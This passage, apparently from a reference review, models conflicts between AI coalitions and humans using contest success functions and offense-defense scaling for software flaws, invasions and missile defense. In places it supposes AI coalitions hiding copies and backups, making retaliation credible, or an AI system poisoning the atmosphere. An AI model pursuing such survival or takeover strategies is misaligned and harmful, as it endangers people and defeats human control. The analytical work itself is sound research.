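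*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a whole conflict as a series of battles. The two sides are political movements, one trying to restrict AI to uses that support human workers and the other trying to prevent such restrictions. The mathematics would apply equally to two coalitions of AI systems. Each side splits its strength into equal parts, and the sides fight along a line divided into places. Each battle moves the front one place into the loser's territory, until one side has no territory left. Mathematicians call this process the gambler's ruin, after a gambler who bets one coin at a time until he or his opponent is broke.

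Each battle follows the ratio form with the exponent 1/R, where R is a randomness parameter: the higher it is, the more luck decides the battle. If both sides have k parts, the odds of losing any one battle are r = (B/A)^(1/R), and the chance that A wins the conflict is

(1 − r^k) / (1 − r^(2k)) = 1 / (1 + r^k).

This is the ratio form again, with an exponent of k/R. When R = 1 and the leader has 60 units against 40, its chance of winning is 0.60 with one part on each side, 0.84 with four, and 0.98 with ten. The conflict takes about 13 battles on average with four parts and 48 with ten. The effective m here rises with the number of net defeats each side can absorb before it loses. Speed matters because it lets the front move far enough to decide the conflict in the time available.

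Park and Tegmark also include a parameter, γ, for the attacker's or defender's advantage. It shifts the log-odds of a battle according to whose territory it is fought on. The first battle is on neutral ground. The table shows the leader's chance of winning the conflict if γ doubles the defender's odds, and if it doubles the attacker's. The numbers are illustrative and calculated from their equations, at R = 1 and 60 against 40.

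| Parts on each side | Neither favored | Defender's odds doubled | Attacker's odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.79 |

An advantage for attackers makes a difference in strength less decisive. The side that wins the first battle then attacks in enemy territory with better odds, so the weaker side can win through early luck. However many parts there are, the stronger side's chance of winning never rises above 0.80. An advantage for defenders has the opposite effect. Each side usually loses when it attacks, so the front keeps returning to the middle, and the conflict lasts long enough for the difference in strength to matter more. All this assumes that winning a battle gains only ground. A winner that also captured resources would have a further advantage in later battles.

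### Would self-improvement raise m or lower it?

Speed is probably the best reason to expect m to rise, since it requires only that engagements become more numerous and stay at least partly independent. Copying could also raise m by reducing randomness. In a human army, it is partly luck whether a good or bad commander is in charge of a battle. A coalition of AI systems could run copies of its best one everywhere, which would make its performance less variable. Better coordination might also raise m by letting the larger coalition use surplus units that would otherwise sit idle. These are plausible guesses about what advanced systems could do, and no measurement of m in a conflict between AI systems supports them.

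Another argument is that a coalition could exploit a success everywhere at once. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a related effect for ordinary firms. In the model, a successful breach costs a firm λ·α·θ, where α is how widely the firm deploys AI, θ is how capable that AI is, and λ is how poorly the firm's controls contain the damage. Doubling capability therefore doubles the damage from each breach, but it doesn't change the chance of a breach at a given level of security spending.

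Choi assumes this link between capability and damage without claiming to have shown it. Choi reasons that firms get the most out of capable systems by giving them more data and more authority to act, so an intruder who takes over such a system can do more. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22 percent applied access controls consistently. The survey fits the assumption but, as Choi acknowledges, does not directly show that authority rises with capability. Firms can break the link by separating their data and limiting what each system may do.

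Even if the link holds, a more damaging breach makes a victory more complete without necessarily raising m, and it may make the winner harder to predict. If a single breach can end the conflict, there is in effect only one engagement. At 60 against 40 and m = 1, the smaller side wins that engagement 40 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a best-of-101 series. Exploiting a win everywhere would raise m only if a slightly stronger coalition could reliably find such breaches and a slightly weaker one could not.

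One reason m might fall is that a coalition that expects more dangerous attacks can spread its copies over more machines and locations. Armies have done something similar. According to the Dupuy Institute, Lawrence (1996) tentatively concluded in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat* that dispersion stayed fairly constant from 1600 to 1815, but that since the Napoleonic Wars units have spread out in response to deadlier weapons, which reduces their chance of being hit. This is a reason to expect some adaptation when attacks improve, but it doesn't show that larger armies have become less likely to win, which is what a fall in m would mean.

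Dispersal can also reduce a side's chance of winning. In Park and Tegmark's model, the parts of a divided side fight one at a time, and each is weaker than the whole. If 40 units face an undivided 60 at R = 1, their chance of winning is 0.40 when they stay together and 0.31 when they split in two. Park and Tegmark prove that staying undivided is always best against a sufficiently strong opponent. The smaller coalition would therefore gain from dispersing its copies only if they were hard to find or could support one another.

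Redundancy, such as keeping backups, makes it harder to finish an opponent off. Jia and Skaperdas report a version of the contest success function in which a side wins only if it outperforms its opponent by a large enough margin, and the fight otherwise ends in a draw. At m = 1, the chance that A wins is A/(A + cB), where c is greater than 1 and rises with the required margin. If c is 4, a side with 60 units wins 27 percent of the time against 40, loses 14 percent of the time and draws the rest. Without the required margin, it would win 60 percent of the time. In this sense, redundancy makes an advantage less decisive. But among fights with a winner, the stronger side's odds are about 1.9 to 1, up from 1.5 to 1. These results are the same at 600 against 400, whereas equal growth made a decision more likely under the earlier formula for draws.

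Credible retaliation instead changes what victory is worth. Suppose the losing coalition could destroy half of the 100 units at stake. At m = 4 the leader would still have a 0.84 chance of winning, but fighting would bring it only about 42 units on average, less than the 60 it already has. An observer who saw the leader hold back might conclude that its advantage had become less decisive, even though m had not changed. It is again conjecture that AI coalitions could make such a threat believable, or that they could hide enough copies or backups to survive a defeat.

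### What compute buys, and who is attacking

Any attempt to observe m runs into the problem that nobody sees fighting strength directly. Jia and Skaperdas treat it as the output of a production process whose inputs include people, weapons and logistics. For AI systems the main input might be compute. If fighting strength is compute raised to a power a, then the ratio form becomes

C₁^(a·m) / (C₁^(a·m) + C₂^(a·m)),

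where C₁ and C₂ are the two amounts of compute. Data on compute and victories can reveal the product a·m but cannot separate its factors. Suppose a is 0.5 and m is 2, so the observed exponent is 1. If it later rises to 2, luck may have come to matter less (m is now 4), or each coalition may have learned to get more fighting strength out of additional compute (a is now 1).

Better coordination, which seemed to raise m, may instead raise a. A coalition that learned to concentrate its fire would move from Lanchester's linear law to his square law, which would double a and leave the randomness of battle unchanged. The distinction matters for finding the cause, but not for forecasting the winner from compute alone. One could estimate a outside any conflict by testing how much more work a system does with twice the hardware, provided the work resembles fighting closely enough.

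If only one coalition learns to use its compute better, its odds improve even when both have the same amount. A change in m alone cannot do that, and neither can a change in a that both sides share. The same test helps to separate decisiveness from the offense-defense balance. Jia and Skaperdas represent a defender's advantage with weights on the two strengths, which gives log-odds of

ln(w₁/w₂) + m·ln(A/B).

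The weights shift the odds by the same factor at every ratio of strengths, while m sets how quickly the odds change with that ratio. Suppose the weights double the defender's odds and m is 1. A coalition with 60 units wins 43 percent of the time when it attacks a coalition with 40, and 75 percent of the time when it defends. If m rises to 4, these figures rise to 72 and 91 percent, so the larger side gains in both roles. If the defender's weight rises instead, the larger side does better as a defender and worse as an attacker. Observing the same two forces in both roles would also distinguish a defender's advantage from a difference in quality, because an advantage in quality stays with the same side when the roles switch.

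Confusing decisiveness with offensive advantage could lead to the wrong prediction about whether the two sides become better or worse off. In the earlier table of Hirshleifer's model, the two coalitions' combined income fell at every step as decisiveness (m) rose from 1 to 10. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They argue that offensive advantage instead has a U-shaped effect on welfare, which is highest when defense has a large advantage, falls as offense gains, and eventually rises again.

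### Estimates from battles

*Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) estimated the exponent m from battle records. The ratio form fitted best with an exponent of 0.70 (standard error 0.12) for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, and 3.42 (standard error 0.68) for 188 observations from the Second World War. If these exponents applied to the two coalitions, a side with 60 units against 40 would win 57 percent of the time at 0.70 and 80 percent at 3.42.

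The two estimates use different measures of strength, so they don't establish that modern technology made an advantage in strength almost five times as decisive. The seventeenth-century data are counts of people, while the Second World War data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, which is a composite score. A count of people leaves out differences in equipment and skill, and a poor measure of strength usually makes the estimated exponent too low. Some or all of the increase could therefore come from a better measure of strength, which is another form of the a·m problem.

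The older data, from seventeenth-century battles, are more useful for choosing between the ratio form and the difference form. Hwang built a general formula with a parameter ρ that gives the difference form at ρ = 0 and approaches the ratio form as ρ goes to 1. He estimated ρ at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, so these battles fit the ratio form much better, though he calls this conclusion tentative. He could not repeat the test for the Second World War, because a ratio of combat power does not show the size of the gap. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) later used the same family of functions to study how countries divide resources between arms and productive investment.

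A separate analysis, covering a much longer period, suggests that the exponent on numbers alone is low. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and concluded that superior numbers remained important throughout. In the results that Jia and Skaperdas reproduce, raising the attacker's force ratio by one, from an average of about 2.2, adds about 5 percentage points to its chance of success. That corresponds very roughly to an exponent of 0.5. Better leadership added about 45 points and better morale about 27, while better technology had no statistically detectable effect. The estimate for numbers holds leadership, morale and other factors constant, so it is not directly comparable with either of Hwang's estimates.

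The large effect of leadership deserves some suspicion. Jia and Skaperdas point out that the historians who scored each army's leadership and morale already knew who had won, so they may have given the winners higher marks. The political scientists Reiter and Stam examined this possibility in 1998 and thought the bias was not severe, because it would have produced much stronger correlations with victory than they found. Another problem is that the course of a battle affects how much each side commits to it. A side that is clearly winning may hold back its reserves, and one that is clearly losing may give up. Jia and Skaperdas expect this to distort the results less in large battles than in small ones.

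Even reliable estimates of m for single battles would be too low for a whole conflict. With an m of 0.70 in each battle, a side with 60 units would beat a side with 40 in a best-of-11 series of independent battles 69 percent of the time, which corresponds to an m of 1.9 for the series. A conflict between AI systems could contain many more engagements than that, or only one if a single breach settled everything.

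Whether m has changed over time is even harder to establish. Rotte and Schmidt divide the period since 1600 into seven eras of military technology, and other historians divide it differently. In 2011 Jia and Skaperdas knew of no study that had tried to use the data to find when the relationship between strength and victory shifted. They added that the standard statistical tests for such shifts are weak and mostly work only for linear models, and contest success functions are nonlinear.

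## How the balance between attack and defense changes with total investment

In the ratio form with fixed weights for attack and defense, doubling both coalitions' forces leaves the attacker's chance of winning unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, questioned that assumption. They argued that in ground invasions and in the search for software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote with Skaperdas.)

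### Two measures of the balance

Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, defined the balance in 1995 as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that an attacker needs for victory. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition works only if the same ratio applies at every scale. If $3 million is just enough against $1 million, then $6 million has to be just enough against $2 million.

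When attacker and defender both invest more, the balance can shift toward defense. A wall along half a border is of little use because the attacker can go around it, so doubling the spending to cover the whole border makes the wall far more than twice as hard to overcome. Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The German plan relied on the line not covering the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been a significant reason why France had not extended it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

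Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann's definition (1998) avoids the problem by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so the ratio can change as the defender spends more. But both definitions treat success as all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker reaches the required ratio. A campaign of cyberattacks against a power grid might instead have some probability of disabling part of it.

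Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore start from a function F(A, D), which gives the degree of success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. Success might be territory captured or the number of flaws found. If it is simply victory, F is an ordinary contest success function. They define two measures of the balance from it. The first is the ratio-for-success:

D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*).

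Here S* is some chosen level of success, and the measure compares the defender's investment with the least the attacker must invest to reach it. The second is success-from-a-ratio:

F(D/R*, D).

This is how well the attacker can expect to do when the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker does. It generalizes a measure Van Evera (1998) proposed in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. For both measures, a higher value means attacking is easier. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes a ratio-for-success of one third.

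Both measures depend on D, so they can change as investment grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the change offensive scaling when a measure rises with D and defensive scaling when it falls. When a measure rises at low levels of investment and falls at high ones, they call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

None of the formulas in the earlier sections can produce OD-scaling. In the ratio form, success-from-a-ratio is 1/(1 + R*^m), which does not contain D. In the difference form, growing both sides by the same factor helps whichever side is larger, so for a given ratio the attacker's chance moves in only one direction. The version with draws gives purely offensive scaling if a draw counts as a successful defense. With s at 100, an attacker that matches the defender wins 27 percent of the time at 60 units each and 46 percent at 600 each. For the attacker's chance to rise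 and then fall, the model must include something that the defender can finish covering.

### Searching for software flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, "the defender" means everyone with an interest in repairing the software, and this defender can in principle find every flaw in its systems. Attackers value zero days, which are flaws that they know about but the software's developers and users do not, because nobody has repaired them. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero days in the Windows operating system.

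Suppose the software has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw. An attacker who spends A finds min(N, A) of them, the smaller of the two numbers, because it cannot find more than exist. The defender finds min(N, D). If the two searches are independent, the defender misses any given flaw with probability (N − min(N, D))/N. The attacker's expected number of zero days is the number it finds times the chance that the defender has missed each one:

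S = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N.

If both sides put in equal effort x, up to N, the attacker's expected number of zero days is x(N − x)/N. When both add a little effort, the attacker's next find is a new zero day only if the defender has missed it, which has probability (N − x)/N. The defender's next find removes one of the attacker's zero days with probability x/N. The expected number of zero days therefore rises until each side knows half the flaws, then falls. The middle column of the table gives the results for ten flaws.

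| Effort on each side | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.996 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio-for-success also rises and then falls as the defender invests more. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 when the defender invests 2 (a ratio of 1.6), 2 when the defender invests 5 (a ratio of 2.5), and 10 when the defender invests 9 (a ratio of 0.9). If the defender invests more than 9, the attacker cannot expect a whole zero day however hard it searches.

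The last column of the table was calculated for this reference and is much less encouraging for defenders. It assumes that each side finds as many flaws as its effort allows, chosen at random. The attacker then has no zero day only if both sides find the same set, which has a 1 in 252 chance of happening at an effort of 5. An attacker who needs only one zero day therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of finding one until the defender finds the last flaw. The problem is worse in larger programs. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 99, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one the defender missed.

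*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, including "Attackers Only Need One Success", and nine that defenders do, including "Attackers must penetrate all defenses". If the attacker must get through several layers, each with its own flaws, fixing only some of the flaws is worth much more to the defender. Suppose there are three independent layers with ten flaws each, and each unit of spending finds one flaw at random. If both sides spend 9 units on each layer, the defender misses one flaw per layer and the attacker finds it with probability 0.9, so the attacker gets through all three layers with probability 0.9³, or 0.73. If the attacker spends only 2 units on each layer, its chance falls to 0.2 per layer and less than 0.01 overall.

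In the model, growth can also change the value of a fixed lead. Suppose each coalition runs its own software with ten flaws, and searches its own code and its opponent's equally hard. The aligned coalition always puts in 50 percent more effort than the other.

| Effort (aligned / other) | Zero days held by the aligned coalition | Zero days held by the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 / 1 | 1.35 | 0.85 |
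| 6 / 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 / 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 12 / 8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 15 / 10 | 0 | 0 |

At the top of the table, the same 1.5-to-1 lead in effort gives the larger coalition a modest advantage. At 12 against 8, it can attack without being open to attack, because it has found all its own flaws and its opponent has not found all of theirs. At 15 against 10, neither can attack. A contest function with a fixed m and fixed weights would not show these changes, because the ratio of efforts is the same in every row.

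### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Garfinkel and Dafoe made three simplifying assumptions about software: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, no new flaws appear during the search, and the number of discoveries grows in proportion to effort. In an appendix, they relaxed them one at a time and concluded that reasonable changes leave the basic mechanism intact.

The model can include diminishing returns by assuming that each unit of effort examines the code at random, so some effort goes over flaws already found. A side that puts in effort x then finds N(1 − e^(−x/N)) of the N flaws. With ten flaws and equal efforts, the attacker's expected number of zero days still peaks at 2.5, but at an effort of about 7. It then falls slowly, to 2.3 at an effort of 10, 1.2 at 20 and 0.5 at 30. The defender still benefits eventually, but it needs several times the effort, and the expected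 number of zero days never reaches zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that correlation between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender. In the extreme case, both sides use the same tool, which finds flaws in the same order. If they invest equally, the attacker has no zero days. If the attacker invests 6 to the defender's 5, it has one, compared with an expected 3 if the searches were independent. This could matter a good deal for AI systems, because two coalitions descended from similar models might well find similar flaws, whereas human experts look in different places. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the discoveries of highly optimized tools might be more correlated than those of people, but they had no data on this.

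Rescorla (2004) gave an earlier, contrary view of defensive bug-finding in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He looked for evidence that finding and patching flaws had made software better. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given piece of software stays constant over long periods, as one would expect if patching hardly reduced the number of flaws left to find. As Garfinkel and Dafoe present his argument, attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders. If so, defensive search does little to stop attackers, and more investment by both sides would strongly favor them.

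The software model gives the same result as Rescorla's argument when flaws are plentiful and both sides have found few. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the defender's work reduces the attacker's expected zero days from 10 to 9.9. The disagreement is over whether defenders can ever search thoroughly enough to leave that range. Christopher Cramer (2004), replying on a security mailing list, pointed out that Rescorla's low estimate of rediscovery came from assuming a very large number of bugs, few of them discovered. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on another list that, in his experience, others were likely to find many of the bugs he found. Rescorla answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

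A 2017 RAND report, which Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery at the time, supported Rescorla's view but did not settle the question. However, low rediscovery in the past mainly shows that people had found only a small fraction of the flaws, so it is weak evidence about a defender that can run thousands of automated searchers over its own code.

### Breaking through a front

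Garfinkel and Dafoe also model a ground invasion, where military analysts had noticed the effect of scale much earlier. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front, and that with fewer, an attacker can concentrate on a gap and break through. John Mearsheimer later developed the idea while estimating the forces that NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion. A 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also produces OD-scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted a much simpler model that isolates the cause of this scaling.

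In the model, the front has N points. At most M units can usefully fight at one point, because a denser force gets in its own way and is an easier target for artillery. The defender's troops fight from cover, so at any point each defending unit offsets B attacking units. A traditional rule of thumb puts B at 3. All points are alike, no reinforcements arrive, and the defender cannot predict where the attack will come.

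The defender's best plan is to spread its force evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker's best plan is to put M units at as many points as it can fill. At each of these points it loses B·D/N units and the rest get through. If the attacker can fill A/M points exactly, the total that gets through is

(A/M) · (M − B·D/N),

or zero if the bracket is negative. Garfinkel and Dafoe's full formula also handles a point that is only partly filled. The table uses their example, with ten points, a breakthrough ratio of 2:1 and M = 1. The last two columns apply the ratio-for-success measure, with one unit through the line as the required success.

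| Force on each side | Force that gets through | Attackers needed to get one unit through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | No number is enough | – |

With one unit each, the attacker's unit meets a tenth of the defender's force, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With four units each, the attacker breaks through at four points but loses 0.8 of a unit at each. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, exactly enough to stop a full unit of attackers. A larger attacking army would not help, since at most one unit can attack at any point.

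A larger local advantage makes this happen sooner. The front is closed once the defender has N·M/B units, which is 5 at a ratio of 2:1 and about 3.3 at 3:1. If cover gives no advantage (B = 1), the formula for equal forces becomes x(1 − x/10), and the attacker gets the same numbers as in the software model: 1.6 at 2, 2.5 at 5, 1.6 at 8 and none at 10. A flaw that both sides find corresponds to a point where equal forces cancel out.

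The appendix also relaxes the invasion model's assumptions, for instance by allowing reinforcements and a more realistic law of attrition, and the mechanism still works. Lanchester's square law gives a rough check. If an attacker still needs more than twice the defender's numbers at a point, and both sides spread their forces as before, then with equal total forces of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the attacker gets about 1.0, 1.8, 2.4, 2.4 and 0 through, respectively. The attacker does better than before and its best result comes at a higher force level, but it still gets nothing through at 5.

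Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the mechanism with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies misled the German army about where they would land, so it had to spread its forces over many possible sites. The landings were costly even with a large local superiority, and Sword Beach was so congested that the Allies seem to have been near the limit of what they could usefully land there. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany might have comfortably defended every plausible site, and if both had had much smaller ones, the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything on the mainland. The example fits the model, but it consists of two counterfactuals about one battle, and the paper has no data set of battles to test for a peak.

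### Four conditions, and where they fail

Both models are special cases of a more general one. A defender has an attack surface made up of separate points, such as places on a front or flaws in a program. Each side's investment buys some coverage of these points, up to a maximum at each. The coverage at a point determines the attacker's success there, and the results at all the points add up to its overall success. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling:

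- Local defense superiority: an attacker has almost no success at a point that the defender covers fully.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level, the attacker is likely to have appreciable success at one point or more, because it covers that point much better than the defender does.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and has appreciable success if it succeeds at any.

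With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. At some intermediate level it finds a gap, and by the fourth condition the attack as a whole has some success. At a high enough level the defender covers everything and the attack fails everywhere, so the attacker's success must rise and then fall as investment grows. The four conditions are sufficient for this pattern but not necessary. They don't give the level of investment at which success peaks, so all four could hold while the defender is still decades of growth away from safety.

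Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that relies on interceptor missiles, using a model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. The attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. An interceptor destroys its target with probability P, so a missile survives all D/A interceptors aimed at it with probability (1 − P)^(D/A). A surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is therefore

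Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A).

If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.8, for example, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 4 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 40. To hold the number of hits at 4 against 100 missiles, the defender would need about 432 interceptors, which is 43 times as many as before, while the attacker has only 10 times as many missiles.

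The formula would stop applying if the defender could launch enough interceptors to block every path to the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because that many interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. A real ship also could not store or launch nearly that many. They conclude that missile defense is likely a case of purely offensive scaling.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about drone swarms. An attacker might send many cheap drones at an aircraft carrier, and the defender might send up its own swarm to stop them. Defending drones could coordinate their movements, hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, which makes it more plausible that they could fill the space around the target. Growth in swarms would then help attackers first and perhaps defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the later benefit to defenders plausible but far from certain.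 Their analysis also matters less if defenders end up relying on guns or other weapons instead of a counter-swarm.

Saturation can also fail because the attack surface grows. If a coalition doubles its software along with its search effort, the number of flaws may double too. In the software model, raising effort from 5 to 50 while flaws rise from 10 to 100 increases the attacker's zero days from 2.5 to 25. A coalition that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable might never leave the range where growth helps its attackers. It would have a better chance of saturating a small, critical part of its code if it froze that part and checked it.

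Local superiority does not hold when finding a flaw is not enough to remove it, for example when a repair takes weeks to reach every machine. The models don't represent such delays because each has a single round in which both sides use everything they have. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern would usually persist with more rounds, but they did not explore this in depth. They also left several kinds of attack for later work, including phishing, blockades and attacks with pathogens.

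All the scaling results assume that the two sides' investments grow together. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers organizations at the trailing edge of cybersecurity, where that may not happen. A shortage of skilled human operators limits the number of attacks today, and AI could remove that limit by doing the operators' work. A defender that never increases its effort doesn't benefit from saturation. In the software model, if the attacker's effort rises from 2 to 8 while the defender's stays at 2, the expected number of zero days rises from 1.6 to 6.4.

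### Three ways technology shifts the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can change the balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks. It can change an existing form, so that the same investments produce different results. Machine guns and barbed wire did this before the First World War, and most analysts failed to see how far they had shifted the balance toward defense. Technology can also increase how much both sides invest, by making them richer or their weapons cheaper and more effective. In this third case, the function F stays the same, but the two sides move to a different point on it.

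Scholars have paid less attention to the third pathway. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this was understandable when scholars mostly studied ground invasion and measured forces by counting soldiers, since inventions don't increase the number of soldiers very directly. New weapons were also changing the function, which made the effect of quantity hard to see.

They expect quantity to matter more with AI because running another copy of a program costs little, and the cost falls as computing gets cheaper. With automated tools, each side can increase the number of software flaws it finds far faster than a state could enlarge its army. The number of robots might also grow unusually fast, and the military analyst Paul Scharre has suggested that swarms of billions of drones may become possible.

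Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, add that quantitative changes are easier to forecast than qualitative ones, a distinction they borrow from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The first dreadnought battleships were a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. A new kind of weapon usually calls for new tactics, which both sides discover partly by trial and error during wars, so nobody can foresee much of its effect. Adding more of a familiar weapon has more regular effects. They still allow that AI's greatest impact might come from a qualitative change that no one has thought of.

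Better bug-finding tools could act through both the second and third pathways. Both sides would discover more flaws, which would favor the attacker at first, but the tools might also make the two sides more likely to find the same flaws, which would favor the defender immediately. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore regard the short-term effect as ambiguous. The long-term effect depends on whether defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear. If they can, the balance would seem to favor defense decisively. The security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that it will eventually be feasible to find and patch every vulnerability in a piece of software.

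### Has the balance been stable?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. His main evidence is a graph of global war deaths per capita since 1400. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has no clear long-run trend, even though weapons went from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok also points to cybersecurity, where computing has become vastly cheaper since the 1970s without either attackers or defenders winning outright. He suggests this may be because every attacker must also defend itself. An invader has to hold the territory it takes, so an invention that makes invasion easier also makes conquests harder to keep.

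Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The balance describes a particular pair of opponents and usually a particular territory, so a worldwide death rate is at best loosely related to it. Offense-defense theory holds that wars are more frequent when attacking is easy and last longer when defending is easy, as in the First World War, so a shift in either direction could raise the death rate.

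Scholars disagree about whether an offensive advantage causes more war or less. Van Evera argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, finds that changes in military technology and organization since 1648 suggest the opposite. One of his explanations is that an advantage for attackers makes the results of war more variable, which may deter cautious leaders from starting one. Given this disagreement, the number of war deaths can hardly show whether the advantage has changed.

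Some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when offense is strong, so O'Keefe suggests looking at territory. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful political units of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent. This is some evidence of a long-run shift toward offense. But better transport and administration also make large states easier to run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weapons.

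Tabarrok's follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), explains how outcomes can stay stable. He compares fears of a collapse in defense to predictions that declining oil supplies would ruin the economy, which ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to kill a president, so presidents got armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would pay for any defense that worked and cost less than the carrier. Owners can afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets.

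This is a good reason not to expect a wave of assassinations or sunken carriers, as long as an affordable defense exists and arrives in time. It also makes death rates weaker evidence of the balance between attack and defense. When defenders have to spend more to keep their losses constant, the balance has shifted against them, and the shift appears in their budgets. In the missile example, four missiles hit both before and after the buildup, so someone who counted only hits might conclude that nothing had changed, even though the defender was firing 43 times as many interceptors.

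OD-scaling is another reason to be cautious about stable outcomes. In the software model, the attacker expects to find 1.6 zero days at an effort of 2 and again at an effort of 8. An observer who compared only those two points would see no change, even though the expected number rose by more than half in between and would soon fall to zero if effort kept growing.

O'Keefe also doubts that Tabarrok's reason for stability would apply to a conflict between people and AI systems, because people depend on biological processes that software doesn't need. An AI system that no longer needed human labor could, for example, poison the atmosphere without much danger to itself, and would have no reason to develop a defense. Carlsmith described the same handicap, which appears in the general model as a larger attack surface for the coalition that protects people.

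O'Keefe also notes that the worst wars have become deadlier. The graph shows no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several per century since. A commenter offered a different explanation, that wars now involve more of the world at once, and O'Keefe thought this was a good point. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but barely affected the global rate. In any case, O'Keefe distinguishes destructiveness from offensive advantage, and he acknowledges that even the deadliest past wars killed only slightly more than 1 percent of humanity.

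His most important objection is that an attacker needs an advantage only for long enough to win, whatever the long-run trend. Many states have conquered or destroyed others, and the victims gained nothing when their conquerors later had to defend themselves. The same applies to OD-scaling. If two coalitions grow from an effort of 2 to 10, the defender ends up safe in the software model, but only if it survives the period around 5, when the attacker is at its strongest.

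## How the balance moves as a fight goes on

The one-round model of Garfinkel and Dafoe leaves out reinforcements that arrive during a battle, attackers who come in waves, and missiles fired in several salvos. It also cannot show how long a defender has to survive before its investment makes it safe. Their conjecture that more rounds would not usually change the pattern is easy to test for software flaws. (The numbers in the worked examples are again invented.)

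### The rise and fall over time

Suppose a program has a fixed set of flaws, and each side finds each flaw at a constant rate k. If k is 0.05 a month, a side has about a 5 percent chance of finding any particular flaw in a given month. After t months it has missed that flaw with probability e^(−kt) and found it with probability 1 − e^(−kt). If the two searches are independent and the defender repairs whatever it finds at once, the share of flaws that only the attacker knows is

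(1 − e^(−kt)) · e^(−kt).

The product is largest when both factors equal one half, at kt = ln 2, or about 0.69. At that point the attacker alone knows a quarter of the flaws. With k at 0.05, the peak comes after 13.9 months.

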